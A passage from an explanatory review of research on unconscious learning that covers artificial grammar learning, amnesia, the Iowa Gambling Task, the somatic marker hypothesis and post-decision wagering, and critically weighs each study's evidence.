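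Knowlton and Squire also tested people on strings made of new letters. If MTTV is legal, for example, the same string might become HNNP, which contains no letter pair from the learning phase. People with normal memory scored 56% with one set of grammars and 61% with another, compared with 60% and 66% when the letters stayed the same. Some of their knowledge was therefore not tied to particular letters. It may have been knowledge of patterns of repetition rather than of the grammar, because a doubled letter in the middle of a string is still doubled after the change. Computer models that store only letter pairs and triples can also transfer to new letters, and do so better than people.

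### Knowing that a string is legal and knowing why

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people unconsciously learn the whole grammar, but weaker evidence against unconscious learning in general, since knowledge of fragments can also be unconscious.

Dienes and Scott distinguish knowledge that a string is wrong (judgment knowledge) from knowledge of what makes it wrong (structural knowledge). Like the native speaker in their example, a student may be quite sure that MXVT is wrong and have no idea that the trouble lies in MX. Perruchet and Pacteau's recognition test does not rule this out. When students rate MX as new, they make another judgment, about the pair, which may rest on a feeling of unfamiliarity. The rating shows that they can tell MX is odd when they see it alone, but not that they knew MX was the reason when they rejected the string.

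Dulany's marking task comes closer to asking people for their reasons, but people who have to mark something may pick the part of the string that feels wrong without knowing why. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, also found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings. That result is equally consistent with people using conscious rules and with people relying on feelings they can't explain.

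A critic of this distinction can fairly question what knowledge remains unconscious once a person can point to the faulty pair and say that they have not seen it before. Dienes and Scott address this by asking people, after each string, whether they based their judgment on a guess, intuition, a rule or a memory. Correct answers that people attribute to guessing or intuition count as evidence of unconscious structural knowledge. With this method, people report the basis of each judgment right after making it, but it has the usual weakness of subjective measures.

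The method does not always reveal unconscious knowledge. In their conference paper *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars*, Lavrova and Scolari (2025) removed memorising from the task because it might encourage conscious strategies. Instead, 64 students retyped 50 strings of an "alien language" that stayed on the screen as they typed. Half saw strings from a grammar with 21 rules, and half from one with 47. All then took a surprise test with new strings and indicated how sure they were of their answers.

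Lavrova and Scolari report 54% accuracy for both grammars, slightly but significantly above chance. When the students were unsure, they were right 52% of the time with the simple grammar and 49% with the complex one, neither significantly different from chance. When they were confident, their accuracy with the complex grammar rose to 59%, which suggests that they had some idea of what they knew. Yet nobody could describe a meaningful pattern in the letters.

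This surprised Lavrova and Scolari, because earlier research suggested that people learn simple grammars consciously and complex ones unconsciously. But their students learned so little that it is unclear what kind of knowledge they had. The accuracies reported separately for legal and illegal strings average about 52% for the simple grammar and 53% for the complex one, slightly below the stated 54%. Students with the simple grammar accepted 61% of the legal strings and 58% of the illegal ones.

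Judging strings may be a poor way to look for unconscious knowledge, because the task prompts people to look for a pattern. *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* (2024) reports two experiments, with 22 and 43 people, that used memory as an indirect measure. People watched sequences of shapes that followed a grammar, then saw new sequences and tried to reproduce them. If they had learned the grammar, they should have become better at recalling legal sequences than illegal ones. They did not, although they showed learning when they later judged sequences or filled in a missing shape.

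This is the reverse of a typical dissociation, because the knowledge appeared only when people had to think about the pattern. Some of it may still have been unconscious. People made their judgments after the recall task and after seeing more legal sequences, so they had had more time to learn. Recall may also be an insensitive measure of this kind of learning.

Another indirect measure, eye movements, gave a more positive result. For the conference poster *Eye-movements Reveal Learning Inaccessible to Conscious Awareness*, Lavrova and Scolari (2026) tracked the gaze of 65 people as they judged strings. Participants looked longer at letters that broke the grammar and went back to them more often. The accuracy of their judgments did not significantly predict these eye movements. In a second study, 44 people who judged strings made of entirely new letters also looked longer at the violations.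 The effect was no larger when the violation involved a repeated letter, so repetition patterns alone do not seem to explain it.

The poster's title goes further than these findings. People can look longer at a letter because they have noticed that it is odd. Failing to find a relationship between gaze and accuracy also does not show that none exists, and accuracy across a whole test does not show whether someone was aware of a particular violation while looking at it. The second study is still a problem for the view that people learn only pairs of specific letters.

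### Learning in amnesia

Amnesia caused by damage to certain parts of the brain, including the hippocampus and the surrounding medial temporal lobe, leaves people with little ability to form new conscious memories of facts and events. If people need conscious memory of strings or letter pairs to classify new strings, patients with amnesia should do badly at this task.

Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992), in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, compared 13 patients with amnesia with 14 people whose memory was normal. The patients were worse at recognising the strings they had studied but just as good at classifying new ones. They did worse than the others when the experimenters told them to classify each new string by comparing it with the ones they had studied. Conscious memory evidently helps when people try to use it, but they do not seem to need it when they go by whether a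 string seems right.

The fragment account left open the possibility that the patients had forgotten the strings but still consciously remembered the pairs. To test this, Knowlton and Squire showed nine patients and 12 others a mixture of pairs and triples and asked which had appeared in the strings they had just studied. The patients got 57.7% right and the others 67.4%. In the experiment that balanced chunk strength, 11 patients had classified strings with about 59% accuracy, compared with 61% for people with normal memory. Common chunks had influenced both groups to a similar extent, even though the patients could barely recognise them.

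A weak test is less likely to explain this result, because a test that misses conscious knowledge should miss it in everyone, and this one detected more in people with normal memory than in the patients. The conclusion rests on that difference, so it does not require the patients to score exactly at chance. Regression to the mean is not a problem because the experimenters chose the patients for their amnesia, not for low scores on the awareness test. The test also covered pairs and triples, which critics say are what people use.

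The evidence that patients classify normally is weak because it is a null result from only 11 patients. People with normal memory accepted legal strings 22 percentage points more often than illegal ones, compared with 19 points for the patients. With so few patients, a modest impairment could easily have gone undetected.

The results may also be explained without two kinds of memory. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* describes an alternative in which people have a single learning system, and brain damage changes how quickly it learns. Shanks and colleagues have simulated amnesia this way. A weak memory might give someone a rough sense that a whole string is familiar but be too weak to identify a particular pair. Experimenters can produce a similar gap between classification and recognition in healthy people by giving them less time to study. On this view, the patients'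 memory is weaker than other people's but of the same kind. This does not settle whether they are conscious of the little they have retained.

Amnesia impairs some kinds of implicit learning. In some sequences, the last position alone doesn't help predict the next one, but the last two together do. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* reviews studies in which patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe were impaired at learning these sequences. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome may have done well on Nissen and Bullemer's sequence partly because it also contained simpler clues, such as the fact that position 4 never follows position 3.

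*Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005) describes the most extreme case, two men whose medial temporal lobes were so damaged that they had no measurable ability to form new conscious memories. The men saw eight pairs of objects, one pair at a time, and had to choose one object from each. There was no hidden rule to learn, because the same object in a pair was always correct. Healthy people learn this within a few sessions. The two patients needed many weeks, but eventually they chose correctly most of the time. Even then, at the start of a session, they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects.

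The usual criticisms have much less force here. The patients only had to learn which eight objects were correct, so they cannot have relied on some simpler fragment that the experimenters forgot to ask about. Their learning was also too large to be a statistical accident. They could see the objects when they chose but not when they tried to describe the task, so they had more cues for choosing than for reporting. Bayley and colleagues largely answered this objection with a final test, in which they put all 16 objects in front of the patients and asked them to sort the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Healthy people found this easy, but the patients did far worse than they had with the pairs. When they were given the original pairs again, they could once more choose correctly.

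The sorting test also changed the arrangement that the patients had learned to respond to, so it did not test awareness alone. As they reached for an object, the patients may well have felt sure that it was the right one. In Dienes and Scott's terms, that would be conscious judgment knowledge, though the patients had no memory of how they had acquired it. The experiment also involved only two people, who needed weeks to learn what others learn in days. An earlier attempt to train the amnesic patient H.M. on a similar task had produced little or no learning. These two patients show that people can learn to choose correctly without conscious memory, but not how often anyone else does, since healthy people have conscious memory and normally use it.

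## The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis

In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa reported that people with normal memory also start making good choices in a card game before they can say which choices are good. The group proposed that bodily reactions, learned from earlier wins and losses, steer players toward the better cards.

### The game

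In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and four identical-looking decks of cards. They turn over one card at a time, from any deck, and try to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though nobody tells the player this in advance.

| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
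|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 gain |

Decks A and B lose money in the long run, but they look better at first because they pay twice as much per card as the other decks. Someone who takes eight cards from deck B without meeting its penalty is $800 ahead, compared with $400 for eight penalty-free cards from deck D. If the ninth card from deck B carries the penalty, the player is $350 behind overall.

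Players cannot predict when a penalty will come, but they do not need exact figures to play well. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) point out in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that the payments hardly vary, so it is enough to keep track of the penalties. The Iowa group had thought the payoffs too complicated for anyone to work out exactly during the game, so good play would have to depend on a feeling about the decks.

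The experimenter also tells players that some decks are worse than others and that they should avoid the worst ones. Players therefore look for a pattern from the start, unlike people memorising letter strings, so learning without awareness is unlikely in this game.

### How a somatic marker would work

The somatic marker hypothesis predates the Iowa Gambling Task and came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Damasio describes people who had been intelligent and successful and kept most of their intellectual abilities after the damage, but now made very poor personal and social decisions. One of them, known as EVR, had lost this area on both sides of his brain because of a tumour. The Iowa group found that his memory, attention and reasoning were normal or better, yet he could not plan ahead and kept choosing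 unsuitable friends and business partners.

Patients like EVR also reacted abnormally to emotional material, but not to neutral material. Damasio suspected that this emotional change caused their bad decisions, and he proposed a mechanism to connect the two.

Suppose a player takes a card from deck B and loses $1,250. The loss produces an unpleasant bodily reaction, which may include sweating. The player's brain links this reaction to deck B, and Damasio thinks the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is crucial for making the link. The next time the player considers deck B, the brain reactivates the reaction, now called a somatic marker, before they have chosen. The marker makes the player less likely to take the card. Markers learned from good outcomes make an option more attractive. The player can then reason carefully about only the options that still look promising.

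Damasio also described an "as-if" loop, in which the brain areas that represent the body enter the state that a bodily reaction would produce, without the body having to react again. This is quicker because the brain does not have to wait for the heart or the gut. The loop also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a player whose body shows no reaction might still have a marker.

A player who is conscious of a marker might describe it as a gut feeling, but markers can also be unconscious. Feeling a marker is separate from knowing about the decks. Someone could feel uneasy about deck B without knowing what it pays, or know what it pays and feel nothing. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with players being fully aware of the payoffs. Its connection with unconscious knowledge came from one experiment.

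### The 1997 experiment

The Iowa group had already shown in 1994 that ventromedial patients do badly at the game. The 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while the six patients went on preferring the bad ones. EVR played several times without improving. Two years later, the group measured skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become more active. It rose in both patients and healthy people after they won or lost money. Only the healthy people also developed a rise in the seconds before they chose, and it was larger when they were about to take a card from a bad deck. Psychologists call this an anticipatory skin conductance response, and the Iowa group treated it as a sign of a somatic marker.

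*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) combined measurements of choices, skin responses and self-reports in the same game, played by ten healthy people and six ventromedial patients. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, the experimenter stopped the game and asked two open questions: what the player knew about what was going on in the game, and how they felt about it.

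The group used the answers to divide the game into periods. After a short opening in which players had met no penalties, there were three:

- In the pre-hunch period, from about card 10, players had lost money but said they had no idea what was going on.
- In the hunch period, from about card 50, they said they liked or disliked certain decks and guessed which were risky, but were not sure.
- In the conceptual period, from about card 80, they could say which decks were good and bad, and why.

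These are averages, and some people had a hunch by card 30 while others took until card 80.

According to the Iowa group, healthy players began to favour the good decks during the pre-hunch period, when they also began to sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck. Three of the ten players never reached the conceptual period, but they too chose well and showed this anticipatory sweating. The group concluded that nonconscious biases guide people's behaviour before conscious knowledge does.

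The evidence from the pre-hunch period is too weak to support the claim that bias comes before knowledge. Players' skin responses were not significantly larger before bad decks than before good ones, and their preference for the good decks was not statistically significant either. A real difference could easily have gone undetected with only ten healthy players, but the claim depends on that difference.

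Players clearly preferred the good decks in the hunch period, but by then they could say which decks they thought were risky, and that was all they needed to know to choose well. In Dienes and Scott's terms, the players had conscious judgment knowledge (that deck B is bad) without conscious structural knowledge (what makes it bad). The experiment therefore shows that people can choose well before they can explain the payoffs, which is a weaker result than choosing well before they can report anything useful.

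The two open questions may also have missed some of what players knew. Dunn and colleagues judge that these questions meet neither of Shanks and St. John's criteria for awareness tests. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked more detailed questions and found considerably more knowledge.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues answered this criticism in 2005 in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They wrote that their central claim was that emotional signals from past outcomes help people decide, whether or not they are conscious of the signals or of the facts about the decks. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat, because the Iowa group had earlier emphasised that the signals were nonconscious. The charge is fair for the group's 1997 conclusion but less so for the hypothesis, since Damasio's 1994 account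 already allowed for both conscious and unconscious markers.

### Patients who knew and still chose badly

Three of the six patients in the 1997 experiment reached the conceptual period. They could say which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from them. They never developed anticipatory skin responses.

These patients could report the knowledge but did not act on it, which is the reverse of the usual dissociation. The usual criticism that awareness tests are not sensitive enough does not apply here, because a more sensitive test could only have shown that the patients knew more. However, the finding is weak because it comes from only three people.

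The Iowa group argues that the patients lacked the emotional signal that normally turns knowledge into action. To test two simpler explanations, that the patients could not resist the larger payments or did not mind the penalties, the group made a version of the game in which the good decks had larger immediate penalties and still larger delayed rewards. The patients did badly again, this time by avoiding the decks with the larger immediate penalties. They also did badly when the group increased the delayed losses in the bad decks and reduced the delayed rewards in those decks. The group concluded that the patients are insensitive to future consequences in general, which it calls "myopia for the future".

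In all these versions, though, the decks that are better in the long run seem to have looked worse at first. A person who could not give up a first impression would also have failed in every version.

### Reversal learning and the shuffled decks

Reversal learning is the ability to change a choice when it is no longer rewarded. A typical experiment rewards people for choosing one of two stimuli until they do so consistently, then rewards the other one instead. *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007) describes studies in which rats and monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, kept choosing the old stimulus after the switch. People with ventromedial damage have similar difficulty after the switch, although they learn the original reward normally.

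A player of the Iowa Gambling Task has to make the same kind of change, giving up the $100 decks that seem best at the start as the penalties accumulate. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested whether difficulty with this change explained the patients' poor performance. They reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. With these shuffled decks, patients with ventromedial damage performed about as well as healthy people.

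Players of the shuffled game still have to compare decks that mix regular gains with unpredictable losses. Somatic markers are supposed to help with this comparison, so patients without them should have failed the shuffled game too. Fellows and Farah concluded that poor reversal learning largely explains why ventromedial patients do badly at the original game.

They also tested people with damage higher up and further to the side, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. These people did badly at the original game too, but apparently not because of a reversal problem. The Iowa group accepts that such damage impairs performance and attributes this to poorer working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. So doing badly at the game is not in itself a sign of missing emotional signals.

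Bechara and colleagues answer the reversal account by arguing that a person needs a signal to stop in order to abandon an option that used to pay, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. On this view, a reversal problem is one more result of losing the markers. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the patients did well with the shuffled decks. In their reply, they cite Fellows and Farah's study for its results on dorsolateral damage but do not discuss the shuffling.

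People may also be able to reverse a choice without any signal from the body. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper brain region that helps select actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. The same area of cortex sends separate signals to the centres that control bodily reactions. Since strokes and tumours usually damage more than one small area, a patient could lose both functions, and their flat skin responses would then accompany their bad choices without causing them.

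The Iowa group bases two of its other arguments on what patients can still do. First, many do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which people must notice that a sorting rule has changed. But the new rule usually involves a different feature of the cards, such as shape instead of colour, and animal studies have found that switching between features depends on a different part of the frontal lobes from reversal learning. Second, the group reports that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. This is stronger evidence against the idea that patients cannot stop choosing a deck. It suggests that the latest outcome influences them too much and earlier ones too little, and a mathematical model of their choices supported the same conclusion.

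The group's best argument is that a reversal deficit does not explain why some patients choose decks they know are bad. Someone who can say that deck B loses money has already revised their opinion of it. If they still choose it, the failure must occur between forming that opinion and choosing. Calling this failure a "reversal deficit" does not explain it, and Maia and McClelland, who favour the reversal account, agreed that the question remained open. The shuffled-deck results are evidence against a general loss of markers as the explanation, but not against the observation that some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway.

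### What the skin responses could mean

Most studies up to 2006 that measured skin conductance during the game found larger responses before choices from bad decks than before choices from good ones, at least in some players. Dunn and colleagues reviewed these studies and described several reasons to doubt that the responses are warnings that guide choice.

In the standard game, the bad decks also have the larger wins and losses. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger amounts. Players still preferred the good decks, but sweated more before choosing from them than from the bad ones. Their sweating seemed to reflect the size of the possible win or loss rather than whether the deck lost money in the long run.

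Damasio's group replied that markers can record good outcomes as well as bad ones, and that the players might have sensed the danger of a large penalty but overridden that feeling with a conscious judgment that the deck was good overall. Either could be true. But if a larger response can mean that a deck is bad, good, or good but dangerous, researchers cannot test the hypothesis by checking which decks make people sweat more.

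Players also seem able to learn without these skin responses. Crone and colleagues gave 96 students a modified version of the game and divided them into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players had larger skin responses before choosing from bad decks. The moderate players also learned which decks to choose, but their skin responses and heart rates did not differ between good and bad decks. A defender of the hypothesis can say that the moderate players used a bodily signal nobody measured, or the as-if loop.

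If players acquire markers through experience, their anticipatory responses should grow during the game. Suzuki and colleagues found no such growth among 40 Japanese students. The students did sweat more before choosing the risky decks, but how much they sweated was unrelated to how often they chose those decks. Their responses after a card, when they saw what they had won or lost, did predict learning. In contrast, Crone and colleagues found that good players differed from the others in their responses before a card but not after it.

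Finally, the skin response may come too late to influence the choice. Researchers usually measure it in the five seconds before a player takes a card, when the player may already have decided. In a simplified version of the game for monkeys, the skin response followed the decision and seemed to reflect anticipation of the reward. If the same is true of people, the choice causes the response.

### How strong the link is

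In 2019, Simonovic and colleagues combined the results of studies that had measured skin conductance in healthy players. Across 15 studies, players with stronger anticipatory responses chose more cards from the good decks. The correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.27), so skin response accounted for about 5% of the variation in performance. The results were consistent across studies and showed no sign of publication bias.

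The evidence that people sweat more before choosing from bad decks was weaker. Only eight studies provided suitable data, and the average correlation was 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16). Two small experiments by the same researchers found medium to large differences, while the other six studies found small differences or none. The pattern of results suggested that some negative findings had gone unpublished. It is surprising that so few studies reported this comparison, since the Iowa group used it to claim that players' bodies warn them about the bad decks.

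Simonovic and colleagues think the results give the hypothesis some support but acknowledge that good play may cause the stronger skin responses. A player who has worked out that deck B is dangerous may well sweat before taking a card from it.

### Averages and single choices

Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, argue that most of this research tested the wrong claim. Damasio's hypothesis is about single decisions. It predicts that a player's bodily reaction before a particular card will influence whether they take it. Most researchers instead averaged each player's skin responses over the whole game, counted how many good cards the player chose, and compared players with one another.

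Comparing players' averages cannot show whether a particular player chooses better after sweating more. Players who sweat more on average may do better at the game because they are paying more attention. Averages also hide learning, because a player who moves from the bad decks to the good ones can finish with the same total as a player who does the reverse.

The attention explanation explains some of the evidence better than the rest. In nearly all the studies behind the 0.22 correlation, researchers subtracted each player's average response before good decks from their average response before bad decks. This removes much of a player's general tendency to sweat, so an attentive player would not automatically get a high score. But each player gets a single score for the whole game, so it cannot show whether a response before one card affected that choice.

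Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues recommend predicting every choice separately. Their basic model can be written as:

log odds of a risky card = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (card number) + *b*₂ × (player's average response) + *b*₃ × (response before this card − player's average response)

The odds are the probability that the player takes a card from deck A or B divided by the probability that they do not. The coefficient *b*₁ captures learning during the game, and *b*₂ measures how choices differ between players who generally sweat more and those who generally sweat less. The hypothesis concerns *b*₃, which measures whether a player chooses differently when their response is higher than usual for them.

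To check the method, Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues simulated games by 80 players whose true coefficients they had chosen. In two of the simulations, players who generally sweated more took fewer risks. A higher response than usual made a player less likely to take a risky card in one simulation (*b*₃ = −0.3) and more likely to in the other (*b*₃ = 0.3). A standard analysis of averages produced almost the same result for both, −0.07 and −0.05. The new model estimated *b*₃ at −0.29 and 0.32, close to the true values.

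They then reanalysed data from 49 people who had played the standard game in a 2021 experiment by Priolo and colleagues. The original analysis had found no relationship between skin response and choice in this group. In the reanalysis, a skin response one standard deviation above a player's own average raised the odds of a risky card by 14% (95% confidence interval 1% to 28%). For someone equally likely to choose a good or a bad deck, this would raise the chance of a bad one from 50% to about 53%. Players who sweated more in general took slightly fewer risks, but the difference was not significant.

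In this reanalysis, Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues also allowed the effect of the response to change during the game, so the 14% figure describes the start of the game. Their estimates imply that by the last card, a high response lowered the odds of a risky choice by about 5%. They suggest that the response first accompanies risky choices as a preconscious signal of danger, then helps steer players toward safer choices once they understand the decks better. But the change over time was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the effect was distinguishable from zero only during roughly the first 30 cards.

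The result is hard to reconcile with a learned warning. A warning should make people less likely to choose a bad deck, but these players were more likely to choose one after a high response. It should also be weakest at the beginning, before the player has lost anything, but the estimated effect was strongest then. The players may have felt excited or nervous because they had already decided to take a card from a risky deck. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues treat the response as a possible cause because it comes before the player takes the card, but it may still have come after the decision.

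## When players come to know which decks are good

To find out how much the Iowa group's two open questions had missed, Maia and McClelland had two groups of 20 students play the game. One group answered the original questions after 20 cards and then after every ten. The other answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points.

### Asking for figures

Players given the questionnaire began by rating each deck and explaining their ratings. They then estimated their average win or loss per card from each deck. They also gave three simpler figures for each deck: what it paid, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and the size of the average penalty. Finally, they named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game. The ratings came first so that working out the figures could not influence them.

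Maia and McClelland used the three simpler figures to calculate what a player should expect from a deck:

calculated net = pay per card − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

Suppose a player says that deck B pays $100 per card, that two cards in ten carry a penalty, and that the average penalty is $400. Her calculated net for deck B is 100 − (2 ÷ 10) × 400 = $20 per card. She also says that deck C pays $50 per card and that five cards in ten carry a penalty of about $50, so her calculated net for deck C is 50 − (5 ÷ 10) × 50 = $25. Her figure for deck B is far too high, since the deck really loses an average of $25 per card. But she still ranks deck C higher, which is enough to steer her away from deck B.

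Maia and McClelland distinguished three levels of knowledge. At Level 0, a player cannot report anything that favours one of the best decks. At Level 1, she can pick out one of the best decks but cannot report anything about wins and losses that would justify her preference. At Level 2, she can also report that justification. The levels correspond roughly to the pre-hunch, hunch and conceptual periods of the 1997 experiment. The Iowa group claimed that players already choose well at Level 0.

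Maia and McClelland also defined a good choice differently. In the 1997 analysis, every card from deck A or B counted as a bad choice, even early in the game, when those decks usually look better. Maia and McClelland instead counted a choice as good if it came from either of the two decks that had given that player the best average results so far. They judged players' answers by the same standard.

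This standard is fairer to the players, who have only their own experience to go on, but it doesn't test what they know about the long run. Early in the game, a player can count as knowledgeable for favouring deck B. The standard is also lenient. Two of the four decks always count as best, so someone who answered at random would count as knowledgeable half the time.

### Players knew more than they acted on

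Guessing cannot explain the main result, though. Players who had just chosen advantageously nearly always rated one of the best decks highest, and nearly always named one of the best decks as the one to stay with. Each measure had only four exceptions in the whole experiment. Two came from a player who seems to have been choosing at random, and two came early in the game, when players were still trying out the decks.

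Most of the players who chose advantageously also had Level 2 knowledge. Only one seemed to choose deliberately without support from her figures. After 40, 70 and 80 cards she chose well, although neither her estimated averages nor the calculated ones favoured one of the best decks. Her explanations of her ratings were more sensible. For example, she said she had not lost much on deck C. Maia and McClelland count this as conscious knowledge that she had trouble turning into numbers.

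Overall, players identified the best decks more reliably than they chose them. If unconscious knowledge had been guiding them, their choices should have been better than their answers. Maia and McClelland think some players took cards from other decks to learn more about them, or because they liked taking risks.

The group that answered the original open questions had much the same results as the players in Iowa. Three raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment classified the group's answers. Players clearly preferred the good decks in the hunch period, before they could explain why, and in the conceptual period, but not in the pre-hunch period. About 60% never became both certain of the two good decks and able to explain why they were good, whereas only 30% of the Iowa players failed to reach the conceptual period. So these students were not unusually knowledgeable. Players seem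 to have reported more knowledge on the questionnaire because its questions were better.

The raters also noticed that players often had the right idea and later abandoned it. The 1997 experiment treated knowledge as something that builds up from one period to the next. If players can lose it, there may be no single moment when they come to know which decks are good.

### Whether knowledge explains the sweating

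Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis concerns emotional signals and so does not depend on how much players know about the decks. They welcomed the finding that players often knew which decks were best but chose others. They thought it confirmed that knowledge does not guarantee a good decision and that emotion helps people act on what they know.

Maia and McClelland had a simpler explanation for that finding. A player who is not certain which deck is best has to try the others now and then to find out.

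The two sides also disagreed about what causes the skin responses. Maia and McClelland had suggested that players sweat before taking a card from a bad deck because they know it is bad. The sweating would then result from knowledge and need not guide the players' choices. Bechara and colleagues objected that in their experiment the responses had appeared when players had a hunch at most. They also asked why patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat before choosing from them.

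The critics had the better argument about timing. They reanalyzed their data to find when players knew that the $50 decks were good, not just which decks had done best so far. By card 50, at least 80% of the players knew this on every measure. The Iowa group had found no significant difference in skin responses before about that point, so players could have known early enough for their knowledge to cause the difference. However, this compares different players in different laboratories, and nobody had measured the skin responses of the players who answered the questionnaire.

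Maia and McClelland suggested that brain damage could have stopped the patients' knowledge from affecting either their choices or their sweating. This is possible, but it fits the patients' behaviour no better than the Iowa group's account does. Maia and McClelland claimed only that the evidence did not require the somatic marker hypothesis, not that they had refuted it.

### Measuring knowledge and sweating together

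In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured knowledge and skin responses in the same players. Thirty-two people, mostly postgraduates, played for real money with electrodes on two fingers. Half answered the open questions and half the questionnaire. Before each choice, players had to consider the decks for five seconds, during which Fernie and Tunney measured the anticipatory response.

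The point at which players counted as knowing which decks were good depended heavily on how their answers were scored. In the questionnaire group, players first gave their highest rating to one of the best decks at card 22 on average. This is a weak test, since someone answering at random would pass it at about card 30. When players also had to keep giving a correct answer every time they were asked, the average was card 39, and a fifth of the group never met this standard. When they had to rate both of the best decks highest and keep doing so, the average was card 59, and half never met the standard.

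Fernie and Tunney concluded that most players had enough knowledge to guide their choices after about 40 cards. They required consistent answers from the questionnaire group but not from the group asked open questions, since open questions miss more of what people know. This scoring gave similar figures for the two groups, cards 39 and 43. But Fernie and Tunney also defended the scoring on the grounds that it matched when players began to choose well, so the match is weak evidence that knowledge and good choices appear together.

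The players' knowledge was rough. Most gave all four decks negative ratings, so they did not realise that decks C and D made money. But they rated C and D above A and B, which was all they needed to choose well. Fernie and Tunney also found that players who named a deck as best at the first set of questions often picked A or B, and were slow to change their minds when the penalties came. This makes the early knowledge that Maia and McClelland reported less impressive.

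Players' skin responses did not differ significantly between good and bad decks, either before or after they showed knowledge. Because the experiment found no sign of a bodily warning, it cannot settle whether the warning or knowledge comes first. It suggests that people can learn the game without such a warning, or at least without one that shows up in skin conductance. Fernie and Tunney acknowledge that this is a null result from a crude measure.

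Fernie and Tunney did find that players who eventually showed knowledge reacted more strongly to penalties from the bad decks before they had that knowledge than afterwards. They allow that this stronger reaction could be the first stage in forming a somatic marker. It could also be a response to losing a lot of money unexpectedly.

### Betting instead of answering

In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed a measure of awareness, called post-decision wagering, that does not require people to describe what they know. A person makes a decision and then bets on whether it was correct (Persaud, 2009, *Post-decision wagering*). She wins the amount she bet if it was correct and loses that amount if it wasn't. The method assumes that she will bet high if she is aware that her decision is correct.

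If *s* is the stake and *p* is the probability that she is right, her expected winnings are

*s* × *p* − *s* × (1 − *p*) = *s* × (2*p* − 1).

The expected gain is positive whenever *p* is above one half, and a larger stake then earns more on average. Someone who only wants to make money should therefore bet high on even a faint hunch. If she is usually right but keeps betting low, she seems not to know that she is right.

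Persaud, McLeod and Cowey first tried the method on G.Y., a man with blindsight. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he correctly judged whether a faint pattern was present 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But he bet high on only 48% of his correct answers, although he did bet high when he consciously saw something.

The researchers then had people judge whether strings of letters followed an artificial grammar. People classified 81% of the strings correctly. They bet high on 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were right. But we can calculate from these figures that they were still right on about 78% of their low bets, so they gave up a good deal of money.

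In the gambling task, players chose a card and bet on it before turning it over. The stakes were $20 or $40, according to another article in Scientific American. Players came to prefer the good decks, but they usually drew at least 30 cards from those decks before they began to bet high with confidence. Persaud and his colleagues took this delay to mean that players were choosing well without being aware of it.

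The delay depended on which questions the experimenters asked during the game. Wang, Krajbich and colleagues (2012) report in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* that when Persaud's team interrupted the game with the Iowa group's open questions, players still chose well before they bet well. With Maia and McClelland's questionnaire, players started to do both at about the same time.

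### Why someone who knows might bet low

A high bet can win more but also lose more. Many people dislike losing a sum of money more than they like winning the same sum, which economists call loss aversion. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* points out that the way people weigh gains and losses can distort wagering as a measure of awareness.

Suppose that a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. The value of betting *s* with a probability *p* of being right is then *s* × *p* − 2 × *s* × (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is more than two thirds. A player who knows she has a 60% chance of being right will bet low, and an experimenter will conclude that she is unaware. Dienes and Seth found in 2010 that the more people avoided risk, the more unconscious knowledge they seemed to have when wagering was the test.

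Loss aversion explains the grammar results less easily. If people knew they were right 78% of the time when they bet low, they would have to feel a loss about three and a half times as strongly as a gain to choose the low bet. But 78% is an average, and some of the low bets may have been on strings that people found hard, where their chance of being right was much lower.

Critics including Konstantinidis and Shanks have also objected that it is hard to define the best way to bet. A judgment about a letter string is either right or wrong, but a good deck has some cards with penalties, and most cards in a bad deck may have none. Since penalties are equally rare in decks B and D, a player betting that the next card will have no penalty has as much reason to bet high on deck B as on deck D, even if she knows that deck B loses money in the long run.

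### A game designed to measure caution

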